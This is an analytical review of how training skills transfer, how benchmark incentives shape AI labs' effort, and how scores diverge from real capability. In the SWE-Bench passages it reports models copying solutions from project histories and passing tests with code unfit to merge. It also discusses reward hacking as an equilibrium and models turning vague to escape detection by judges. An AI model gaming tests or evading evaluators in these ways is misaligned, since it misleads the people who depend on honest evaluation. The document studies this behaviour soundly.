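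The 18 models also differed in their data and training methods, so Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one small model. They trained each copy on 40,000 problems, one in mathematics, one in programming and one in subjects that need more general knowledge. Training in mathematics improved programming and vice versa, but neither reliably improved performance in law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-heavy subjects also improved mathematics and programming. The legal and medical benchmarks mostly had stored answers, so the study measured how well skills spread to other checkable questions. Results might differ for tasks such as drafting a contract or talking to a patient.

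Training in one checkable area often improves a model's performance in others, but experiments disagree about which areas benefit. *REASONING GYM* (2025) found that practice at games raised a small model's algebra scores by 21.8%. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models in one area, tested them in another, and found improvement in nine of 12 pairs. Mathematics transferred most broadly, and writing database queries gained little from training in other areas. But *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training in mathematics helped with puzzles and hindered programming. The training method also affected transfer in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), where models that learned mathematics through reinforcement carried more of it over to other tasks than models that learned by copying worked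 solutions. The models that copied solutions often lost some of their other abilities.

Yin and colleagues' experiment is the most informative because it includes open-ended conversation and separates two things that usually change together, the prompts a model is trained on and the way its answers are scored. They trained copies of the same model on 5,000 prompts each. To test conversation, they had another language model judge the replies against those of a reference system and counted how often the judge preferred the trained model's reply. All figures in the table are percentages.

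| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics prompts, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
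| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on automatically checked mathematics improved programming scores by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but on AlpacaEval the gain was only 45% as large as the gain from training on conversation, and on Arena-Hard it was 71% as large. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from a range of subjects, didn't close the gap and scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

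Skills also spread in the other direction. The model that practised only on chat prompts, and never saw a correct answer, did almost as well in mathematics as the one that trained on mathematics. This is hard to square with a simple reading of verifier's law, because chat is harder to verify than mathematics, yet it was easy to train on and helped with mathematics. A defender could reasonably reply that the reward model had made conversation checkable, using a large set of human preferences collected beforehand. But this means that a task's verifiability depends partly on how much work somebody has put into building a way to score it.

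The order of training mattered too. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat model further on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, though its Arena-Hard score barely changed. Mixing chat and mathematics prompts kept the gains in mathematics and most of the gains in conversation, at least at this scale.

The conversation scores call for some caution because they come from a language model. The reward model had learned from similar preferences, so training on chat may partly have taught the model to score well with this kind of judge. A second judge gave every model a much lower score but ranked them in the same order. The starting model also had little practice at following requests, so some of the improvement from training on mathematics may only reflect learning to answer them at all. The models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and every test involved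 a single reply. None of these experiments tested whether skill in mathematics helps a system with work that takes weeks to judge, such as running a team.

### Whether all capabilities rise together

Ord thinks this kind of training explains why AI's capabilities are so uneven, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin's (2026) summary of the interview. Mathematics and programming improved hugely because a model could try a problem repeatedly and reinforce whatever worked. Almost everything else lacks such a loop. A café eventually makes or loses money, for example, but a model might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés to learn from that result.

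Ord accepts that a model that learns in mathematics to stop and check its work can do the same elsewhere, but doubts that much more transfers. Ord also doesn't expect AI judges to make up for this completely. A judge penalises the mistakes it can detect, which may teach a model to be more accurate or just to be too vague for anyone to identify an error. Ord finds it increasingly hard to point to outright mistakes in answers to open-ended questions, but can't tell whether the answers have become more accurate or just vaguer.

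Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* states that every capability the company can measure has so far "followed the same curve", including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. The essay suggests that good research judgement may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes.

The essay's evidence comes from Anthropic's own work. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks, up from 26% six months earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude. Anthropic also collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude judge, given the outcome of each session, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64% for the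 best one in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. This suggests that the judge doesn't simply favour AI and that the models remained well behind good human decisions. The essay acknowledges large gaps in choosing goals.

The claim about "the same curve" is difficult to test because the measures have no common unit. In about a year, Claude went from a threefold speedup to a 52-fold one on the fixed goal of making a small training program run faster. Nobody can say whether that is faster or slower progress than going from 51% to 64% in choosing research steps. The claim also covers only capabilities that Anthropic can measure. Even its less tidy examples come from software and AI research, where code eventually runs or crashes, so the claim doesn't directly bear on Ord's café.

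Ord is also mostly describing how good AI is at different kinds of work, while Anthropic is mostly describing how fast it is improving. AI could be much worse at running a café than at programming and still be improving equally fast at both. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge freelance projects, have also risen steeply, which counts against the idea that AI improves only where a program does the grading. Neither kind of evidence addresses Ord's stronger claim that nobody has a good account of how AI would become superhuman at such work.

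### Messier tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has looked at levels and trends in AI performance separately. It measures an AI agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes in half of its attempts. In an analysis published in 2025, METR also rated its longer tasks, mainly in software and machine learning, for 16 "messiness" features that make real work harder than a test, such as a novel situation, a resource that can run out or a need for real-time coordination. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has.

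Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted. Each additional messiness feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, and messiness accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation that length did not explain. But METR found that agents had improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks.

Parallel trends like these imply a delay whose length depends on how quickly agents improve. Suppose an agent's time horizon on messy tasks is a quarter of its horizon on tidy ones, and both double every seven months. Performance on messy tasks is then two doublings, or 14 months, behind. If both double every four months, the recent pace according to Anthropic, the delay is eight months. On this reading, poor measurability would delay progress on messy tasks but not prevent it.

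METR's tasks cover only part of the messiness range, however. They scored 3.2 out of 16 on average, and none scored above 8. By METR's own estimate, writing a good research paper, a fairly ordinary piece of academic work, would score between 9 and 15, which is higher than any task in its "messier" group. If the slope stayed the same, a task with nine features would have a success rate about 47 percentage points lower than an average METR task of the same length. But nobody knows whether the slope stays the same or the trends remain parallel beyond 8. Agents might improve more slowly on tasks that depend on other people's reactions or on a goal that changes halfway through.

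All of METR's tasks, even the messier ones, also had outcomes that a program could score, so the comparison is only weak evidence about work that lacks such a check. The analysis came too early to show the full effect of verifiable rewards. Reasoning models had been public for only about six months, and most of the training that might have made performance on checkable and uncheckable work diverge came later. METR has since found rapid growth in time horizons in several other areas, though at different rates.

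## When effort on scored capabilities helps or harms the rest

Transfer experiments show how training on one kind of task affects a model's other skills. A developer also has to divide its engineers, computers and money among those skills, and a popular benchmark may change that division. Economists have studied a similar problem with employees, and their models show when rewarding measurable work harms work that is harder to measure.

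### Employees with several tasks

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and their staff respond strongly to bonuses. They start from the fact that most jobs combine several tasks, some easier to measure than others.

In the model, an employer (the "principal") cannot observe how an employee (the "agent") divides their effort. The employer sees only imperfect measures of the results and can attach a bonus to each. The employee weighs the bonuses against the strain of the work and the risk that bad luck will spoil a result. A bonus for one task draws more effort to it, but can also make it harder to put effort into the others, for example because the employee has fewer hours left. In that case, the employer may do better with a smaller bonus or none. Holmstrom and Milgrom's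 example is a teacher on a fixed salary, who has less reason to teach to the test than one whose pay depends on pupils' scores.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the argument to the rewards that developers give AI systems. A developer can fairly easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for helping traffic flow by accommodating other drivers is much harder. The developer may therefore have to reward quick arrival less than it could, because a strong reward for that would outweigh a weak and unreliable one for courtesy.

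### From employees to AI labs

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt the model to benchmarks. A benchmark designer takes the employer's place and decides how much each question or capability counts towards the total score. An AI lab takes the employee's place and decides what to work on. The model has these parts:

- a is the lab's effort on each activity, such as pretraining on more text or collecting more worked examples.
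- y is the result on each capability.
- A is a matrix showing how much each activity improves each result.
- ε is random noise in the results, and Σ is its covariance matrix, which gives the variance of each result and shows how the errors move together.
- C is a matrix of effort costs, including whether work on one activity makes another more or less expensive.
- v is the weight of each capability in the published score.
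- w is the value society places on each capability.
- r is the lab's aversion to risk, which is zero if the lab cares only about its average score.

The results are y = Aa + ε, and the effort costs the lab ½aᵀCa. (A raised T swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and a raised −1 marks its inverse.) The lab chooses the effort that maximises its expected score minus this cost and a penalty for risk. That effort is a\* = C⁻¹Aᵀv, and the expected result is Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ.

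Haupt and colleagues call M "improvability". Each entry gives the change in one result when the designer puts one more unit of weight on another, so a negative entry between two capabilities means rewarding one reduces the other.

The designer wants the greatest social value after subtracting the lab's costs and the burden of risk:

W(v) = wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv

The best weights are v\* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw. If the lab is indifferent to risk and every capability has a score, this simplifies to v\* = w, so each capability's weight should equal its value to society. Problems arise when a capability has no score or a noisy one.

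### Two capabilities and one score

Suppose a lab can work on coding and on advice to bereaved people, but only coding has a score, so v = (1, 0). Each activity improves only its own capability, so A is the identity matrix, and the lab is indifferent to risk. The cost matrix is C = [[1, g], [g, 1]], where g is positive if the two kinds of work compete, perhaps because the same engineers have to do both, and negative if they support each other, perhaps because they share tools or data.

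The lab's effort is then (1, −g)/(1 − g²). Effort is measured relative to what the lab would do without a benchmark, so a negative number means the lab puts in less than it otherwise would. The table covers the case where society values both capabilities equally, with w = (1, 1).

| | Competing (g = 0.5) | Independent (g = 0) | Supporting (g = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in coding | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
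| Change in advice | −0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Net social value | 0 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Best weight on coding if advice has no score | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Net value with that weight | 0.17 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Net value if both have accurate scores | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |

When coding and advice compete, coding gains 1.33 and advice loses 0.67. The net gain of 0.67 is just enough to offset the effort, so society would have been as well off without the benchmark. When they support each other, the same benchmark also improves advice, even though nobody scores it. Whether a coding score displaces advice therefore depends on how the two kinds of work interact, not only on whether advice is scored.

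The fourth row of the table shows Holmstrom and Milgrom's recommendation. If advice has no score and competes with coding, the designer should halve the weight on coding. As g approaches 1, the best weight approaches zero, which is equivalent to the teacher's fixed salary. But if the two support each other, the weight on coding should exceed coding's own value, because effort on coding also improves advice.

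A missing score can still reduce net value when the capabilities support each other. At g = −0.5, advice improves by 0.67 without a score but would improve by 2 with an accurate one. Not scoring advice lowers net value by 0.67, the same loss as when the capabilities compete. So advice can need its own benchmark even if coding benchmarks don't harm it.

Displacement also requires that the lab was already putting some effort into advice. If it never had, then with g = 0.5 it would put 1 unit into coding and leave advice at zero.

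The example leaves out direct transfer, in which training on coding itself changes the quality of the advice. Suppose each unit of coding effort adds s units to advice. The change in advice becomes (s − g)/(1 − g²), so advice improves if transfer (s) is stronger than competition (g) and gets worse if it is weaker. Experiments that train a model on mathematics and then test its conversation estimate something like s. They provide little information about g, which depends on how a company moves people and computing time when a benchmark becomes popular. Researchers might learn this from a developer's internal records, but not from training a model in a university laboratory.

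### Noisy scores

Even a designer who values two capabilities equally should give less weight to the one with the noisier score. Suppose M is the identity matrix and each capability has a social value of 1. The best weight for a capability is then 1/(1 + rσ), where σ is the variance of the noise in its score. A capability with a noiseless score gets a weight of 1, and one with rσ = 3 gets 0.25.

A risk-averse lab dislikes spending money on a result that may come down to luck, and Haupt and colleagues count that burden as a cost to society. Giving the noisy capability its full weight of 1 produces a net value of −1, while a weight of 0.25 produces 0.125. Some skew towards steady scores is therefore efficient and doesn't prove that benchmark designers are careless or biased.

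That is only a limited defence of current benchmarks, because the noisy capability still gets a quarter of the weight, while leaving it out gives it none. Leaving it out could make sense if a test were expensive to build, but the model doesn't include that cost. Designers can also reduce noise, for example by using more questions or more judges. Cutting the variance to a third would double the best weight to 0.5 and the net value to 0.25.

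A measure can also be free of noise and still measure the wrong thing. In the model, a perfectly repeatable check, such as whether a reply mentions a helpline, should get a low weight if what it measures has little value to society.

When capabilities compete, a noisy score for one also lowers the best weight for the other. With g = 0.5, a steady coding score and an advice score with rσ = 3, the best weights are 0.625 for coding and 0.25 for advice. Advice then falls by 0.08, compared with 0.67 when coding has full weight and advice has no score. Here a poor measure of advice is much better than none, provided the designer also lowers the weight on coding.

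Competition between labs can reverse the case for favouring steady scores. In an appendix, Haupt and colleagues analyse two labs competing for a prize, such as the customers who choose the top model on a leaderboard. Their formula keeps the same form, but a number that can be negative replaces r. This number is negative when the prize is large compared with the noise. Both labs then put too much effort into competing, even though only the winner's model goes into use. A noisier score can help by weakening the incentive to compete, so the best weights favour capabilities with noisy scores.

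### An audit of benchmark questions

Haupt and colleagues also estimated social value, improvability and noise for questions in OLMES, a standard set of language-model tests. OLMES includes MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a description.

To measure social value, they used a survey in which 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to automate particular tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. Claude Opus 4.5 matched each question to the five work activities that the question drew on most. When the analysis assumed AI would work alone, only 6% of the weight fell on activities where workers welcomed both automation and AI assistance. Whether the analysis assumed AI would work alone or alongside a person, between 27% and 29% of the weight fell on activities where workers wanted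 little or no AI involvement.

Mathematics did particularly badly. For each of the 52 mathematics questions in a sample of 317, there was a general-knowledge question that did at least as well on both kinds of worker preference and better on at least one. This suggests that tests with clear right answers can attract effort to work that people care less about. But workers' wishes are a narrow definition of social value that, as Haupt and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out consumers, students, scientists and safety. For example, an engineer who enjoys calculating may not want AI to do it, but the people who cross the engineer's bridge would welcome a second check.

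The ranking also depends on which model matches questions to activities. When GPT-5.2 replaced Claude, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.67 for automation and 0.50 for assistance, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The result for mathematics is more reliable, since it also held when two people separately matched a subset of 28 questions.

The team estimated improvability by comparing versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that had received different amounts of training. Imitating worked examples was the cheapest way to improve performance on 50.3% of the questions, reinforcement learning on 35.4%, and more pretraining on 14.3%. The median cost was 29 times higher for the pretraining group than for the worked-examples group. Haupt and colleagues infer that a benchmark that counts all questions equally would steer labs towards those where imitating worked examples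 helps.

That inference needs caution because the worked examples and the reinforcement learning both consisted of mathematics. The estimate for a question about Plato therefore measures how much mathematics practice helps with philosophy, and practice in philosophy might have taken far less effort. The rankings are also imprecise. A question about dog tricks ranked 1,489th for least effort required, but its 95% interval ran from 194th to 13,373rd.

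The audit also cannot show whether capabilities compete. It estimates the three properties question by question and doesn't recover the full matrix M, whose entries between capabilities determine whether rewarding one harms another. The team also excluded questions the models almost always got right or wrong, and questions on which more training appeared to lower performance, where displacement would have shown up.

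The team measured noise across eight training runs of a model with 410 million parameters. The runs differed only in their random starting conditions. After adjustment for difficulty, HellaSwag was about three times as noisy as MMLU. A computer can check both tests against stored answers, so easy, indisputable scoring doesn't guarantee stable results. HellaSwag may be noisier because its wrong answers are deliberately plausible, so a small difference between two runs can change which answer the model picks.

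Both models were tiny compared with commercial ones, and Haupt and colleagues don't know whether noise grows or shrinks with model size. Every question in the audit was multiple-choice, so it compares easily scored questions only with each other and provides no direct evidence about capabilities such as managing a team. The audit also doesn't calculate the best weights, which would require choosing a value for r and settling on one definition of social value.

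### Finite evaluation and neglected qualities

The AI system itself can also take the employee's place, with its developer as the employer. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use this version to argue that any AI system trained on incomplete scores will neglect the qualities that the scores leave out. Their main result rests on four assumptions:

- The quality of a piece of work has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
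- The evaluation covers some dimensions and leaves out others.
- The AI's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The AI has a fixed budget of effort to divide among the dimensions.

They also assume that effort on one dimension improves only that dimension, with diminishing returns. A share λ (between 0 and 1) of the AI's behaviour follows the evaluation, and the rest follows the developer's real goals, which the AI has partly absorbed in training. The AI therefore gives an unscored quality worth w to the developer a weight of only (1 − λ)w, while the reward adds extra weight to scored qualities.

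Wang and Huang prove that, as long as every dimension gets some effort, each unscored dimension gets less than it would in the ideal allocation, and the work is worth less overall. The proof is by contradiction. The incentive to work on unscored dimensions falls by the largest proportion, so if they got as much effort as in the ideal allocation, the scored dimensions would get more than in that allocation, and total effort would exceed the budget.

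The theorem guarantees a loss, but not necessarily a large one. Suppose an AI has 100 units of effort for two equally valuable qualities, and the quality achieved in each is the square root of the effort. The best split is 50 units each, for a total quality of 14.1. If only one is scored, with a reward equal to its value and λ = 0.5, the AI puts 80 units into it and 20 into the other. The unscored quality falls by 37%, but the total falls by only 5%, to 13.4.

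Because the comparison is with an ideal, the theorem can also hold while users see the AI steadily improve at everything. If the budget in the example tripled to 300 units, the unscored quality would get 60, three times as much as before but still far short of the ideal 150.

This model assumes a fixed budget, so any effort added to one quality must come from another. It has no equivalent of the negative g or the transfer s that allowed advice to improve alongside coding. Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on one quality may also help another, and state without proof that this would weaken the neglect but not remove it. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether displacement happens when skills transfer.

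The assumption about evaluation is also questionable. A single overall grade is enough to give an AI the right incentives if it responds to every quality in proportion to its value. A café's profit, for example, reflects its coffee, service and rent without a separate score for each. Wang and Huang argue against relying on such a grade because it gives the AI only one dimension of information, however sophisticated the grader. Economists call this remedy "selling the firm to the agent", and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an AI version, in which a system that tags photographs for a social network would also be rewarded for the network's growth or penalised for bad publicity. The drawback is noise, since bad publicity can have many causes besides a badly tagged photograph.

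Wang and Huang's second result concerns AI agents with many tools. They assume that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and that a fixed share of tool pairs each add another, because the agent has to combine the two tools correctly. If every pair adds one, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100 tools. Coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

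This follows from the assumptions, but it counts all dimensions equally. Many pairs of tools may hardly matter, so a developer who covers the important ones could have low coverage but only a small loss. Wang and Huang propose a good test, giving the same model more tools and seeing whether it gets worse on qualities that nobody scored, but they don't report running it.

### The measurability gap

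Catalini and colleagues calculate the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a human wage, minus the share whose results people can check within a set budget.

In the core version of the model, the cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power. The cost of checking it is the wage multiplied by the time until the outcome is known, divided by the checker's experience. That time can range from milliseconds for a programming error to years for a bad investment.

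The gap can understate the problem because it subtracts one total from another. Suppose AI can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 50%, so the gap is 10 percentage points. If only 30% of tasks are in both groups, AI can cheaply do another 30% that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues recognise this and treat such tasks as the real source of danger.

Their paper contains formal proofs, but several of its most striking claims are assumptions or sketches.

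| Claim | How the paper supports it |
|---|---|
| AI will eventually do almost every task for less than a human wage | Derived, if automation costs fall in proportion to computing power and that power grows without limit |
| People will become less able to check AI's work | Derived, if automation removes the junior work that builds experience and no other practice replaces it |
| AI will drift away from human intentions as the gap widens | The drift is assumed, and the level at which it settles is derived |
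| Using AI to check AI creates false confidence | Assumed, through a large penalty for shared errors |
| Pay will depend less on skill and more on how hard the work is to measure | Sketched, with the full treatment left to a later version |

The drift claim depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, settles at T/(T + ηΔm), where T is the share of human time spent on oversight, Δm is the gap when it is positive, and η is the system's sensitivity to the gap. With η = 1 and a gap of 0.4, raising oversight from 10% to 50% of human time lifts alignment from 0.20 to 0.56. With η = 0.1, alignment would already be 0.71 with 10% oversight. The formula gives the direction of the effect, but its size depends on η, which the paper doesn't estimate.

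The measurability gap also differs from displacement. In Catalini and colleagues' model, AI takes on work that is hard to check, and the danger is that nobody notices when it does the work badly. The model's core version allows a task to be both easy to automate and slow to check. If slow checking also makes a task harder to train AI on, as verifier's law predicts, AI would take on this work later than the model suggests.

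Much then depends on whether AI can help with the checking. Catalini and colleagues let the cost of automated checking fall as computing power grows, which could close the measured gap. They remain pessimistic because they assume that an AI checker will miss the same errors as the AI it checks. That is plausible when two similar language models judge a business plan, but much less so for a mathematical proof, where the checker is a small program that applies fixed rules. They also list proofs among the tasks that people can safely hand over. For the work in between, someone would have to measure how often an AI checker and the system it checks miss the same errors.

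## How scores come apart from the capabilities they stand for

In Haupt and colleagues' model, a lab can raise its score only by improving the capability or by being lucky. In practice, a score can also rise because the model saw the answers during training, or because it writes code that passes every test but that no programmer would accept. Counting tests would not reveal a coverage gap here, because the capability does have a test, even though the test is misleading.

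### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. For example, a central bank may notice that the money supply and inflation rise together. If it then sets a target for the money supply, banks change how they hold and lend money, and the link weakens. Goodhart's law is now better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

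The psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar conclusion about social programmes. According to Campbell's law, the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was meant to monitor. The distortion of the work is a second harm, and a form of displacement. If teachers drill their pupils for an exam, the results become a worse guide to what the pupils know, and the pupils may also learn less.

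### Conditions for proxy failure

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that these laws describe one process, which they call proxy failure. They open with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid residents for every dead rat and later for every rat's tail. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but people soon saw tailless rats around the city, and some residents had begun breeding rats.

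The theory has four parts: a regulator (the officials), a goal (fewer rats), agents (the residents) and a proxy (the tails). In AI development, the regulator might be a company choosing between versions of a model, with a benchmark score as the proxy. Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are ways to raise it that are at least partly independent of the goal. Even if nobody intends to cheat, a training program that reinforces whatever scores well will sooner or later reinforce a shortcut, if there is one. John and colleagues expect shortcuts to be more common in more complex systems, but acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this.

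The two conditions push scores away from the capabilities they stand for, but other forces can resist that pressure. Some proxies are so closely tied to the goal that they are almost impossible to fake. A computer-checked proof comes close to this if the goal is a correct proof. Competition can also discourage the use of misleading scores, since a company that picks its models by one may lose customers. Even an inflated proxy can remain informative. School grades, for example, can rise every year and still show which pupils in a class did best.

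One commentary published with the article pointed out that rules of thumb also rely on proxies but don't fail through feedback, perhaps because the person using the rule and the agents it applies to want the same thing. Another disputed two of the examples from biology and stressed how hard it is for an animal to produce a signal. Both are reasons to ask who gains from a higher score and how easily they can get it. A third commentary noted that people adopted objective measures because personal judgement was often unjust. Dropping a corrupted metric may therefore bring that injustice back.

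### Four variants

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns that a suspicious score cannot identify the variant by itself, because each variant requires evidence of a particular mechanism. The AI cases below can be matched to variants with varying confidence.

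The regressional variant can arise from chance alone, because picking the highest score selects for luck as well as skill. If half the variance in a set of scores is noise, a model that scores 10 points above average can be expected to score only about 5 points above average on a fresh test. In Haupt and colleagues' audit, for example, a developer who kept the training run with the best HellaSwag score would mostly have selected for luck.

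In the extremal variant, a score that tracks a capability over the usual range stops tracking it at the extreme. SWE-bench Verified may be an example. OpenAI at first considered it a strong signal of progress, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks (16%). If those tasks were impossible to solve from their descriptions alone, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. Near that ceiling, a model can gain little more from skill and has to guess or remember what the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the six-month rise.

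Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, but OpenAI counted at least 16%.

The causal variant occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Better programmers usually score higher, but a model trained on the answers also scores higher without programming any better. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly call for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter appeared around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. This can happen without dishonesty because the projects are public and developers train on public code.

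In the adversarial variant, an agent with a different aim exploits the measure. The company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro, the successor to SWE-bench Verified, from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. This is the clearest of the four cases because the copying left a record. The tester wanted the models to solve the problems, but training had rewarded them for passing tests.

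Flawed tests can also make a model look worse than it is, as when they reject a good repair over an unstated detail. Other tests make it look better. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the fault human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests were so incomplete that a partial repair could pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Errors in opposite directions can offset each other, so a model's total score can be roughly right even when many of its individual results are wrong.

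### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides the best evidence on how far a coding score departs from its goal. METR recruited four programmers who maintain three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The programmers reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models, the newest from late 2025, and decided whether they would merge each one into the project's main code. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each repair.

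Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also had them review original human repairs that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted would receive an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points lower than the automatic test scores. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests. Some of the rejected repairs were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the bug or broke something else in the program.

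The gap probably overstates the models' limitations. The models had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use.

If test scores were becoming a worse proxy for usable code, the gap between them and acceptance rates would widen. METR found that the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points when the analysis included only models that were the best available at their release, and in one of the three projects the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score. These results are only weak evidence that the gap is widening, though the study is strong evidence that passing the tests overstates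 how much of the code is ready to use.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to build a test closer to a maintainer's decision about whether to accept a repair. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects. Each task took over 40 hours of expert work. The maintainers wrote down their requirements for a repair in advance. A repair that fails any "blocker" requirement scores zero, and the other requirements affect the score according to their weight.

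Programs check most of the requirements. They run tests on the repair and check that it changes only the files it should. They also run the model's own tests on the original code to check that they fail, because a test that passes on the faulty code hasn't detected the fault. A language model judges qualities such as readability.

In one task, the model had to send every warning message through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of some long warnings through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same message, but if somebody later changed where the function sends its output, the message would be split. Such code fails on FrontierCode, although it would pass a test of the program's output.

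The maintainers do not read each new repair, so the score is still a proxy for their decision. Cognition also sells models that compete on the benchmark. The best independent check would be to repeat METR's experiment and have maintainers judge the repairs without seeing the FrontierCode scores.

### Medical knowledge and medical help

A test can also mislead when it measures a model alone but is used to support a claim about people who use the model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Oxford experiment on this problem with 1,298 members of the public. Participants read medical scenarios, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control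 group, any source they liked.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in at most 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure. Some participants left important symptoms out of their messages, and some failed to pick out the correct suggestion from the model's replies. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

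The three models had the medical knowledge that the exams tested, but this was poor evidence that they could help a worried person. This gap did not depend on anyone optimising a score, so it is not a case of Goodhart's law. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. A higher exam score would not show that, so the new models would have to be tested with people again.

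### What safety benchmarks measure

A higher score on a safety benchmark may show that a model is more capable without showing that it is safer. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a score for general capability. The title is their term for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

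Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, extended this work to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They adapted two checks from the social sciences. Convergent validity requires tests of the same quality to give similar results, as two bathroom scales should. Discriminant validity requires tests of different qualities to agree less closely, since a scale and a tape measure shouldn't always put people in the same order. The team grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure and compared their rankings of the models. They left out eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings.

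Capability benchmarks did well on the first check, whether tests of the same capability correlate with one another. They mostly did badly on the second, whether those correlations are stronger than correlations with tests of other capabilities. Scores on reasoning tests correlated with one another, but often just as strongly with scores on knowledge tests. Many safety benchmarks did poorly on the first check. Correlations among tests of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content were often close to zero or negative.

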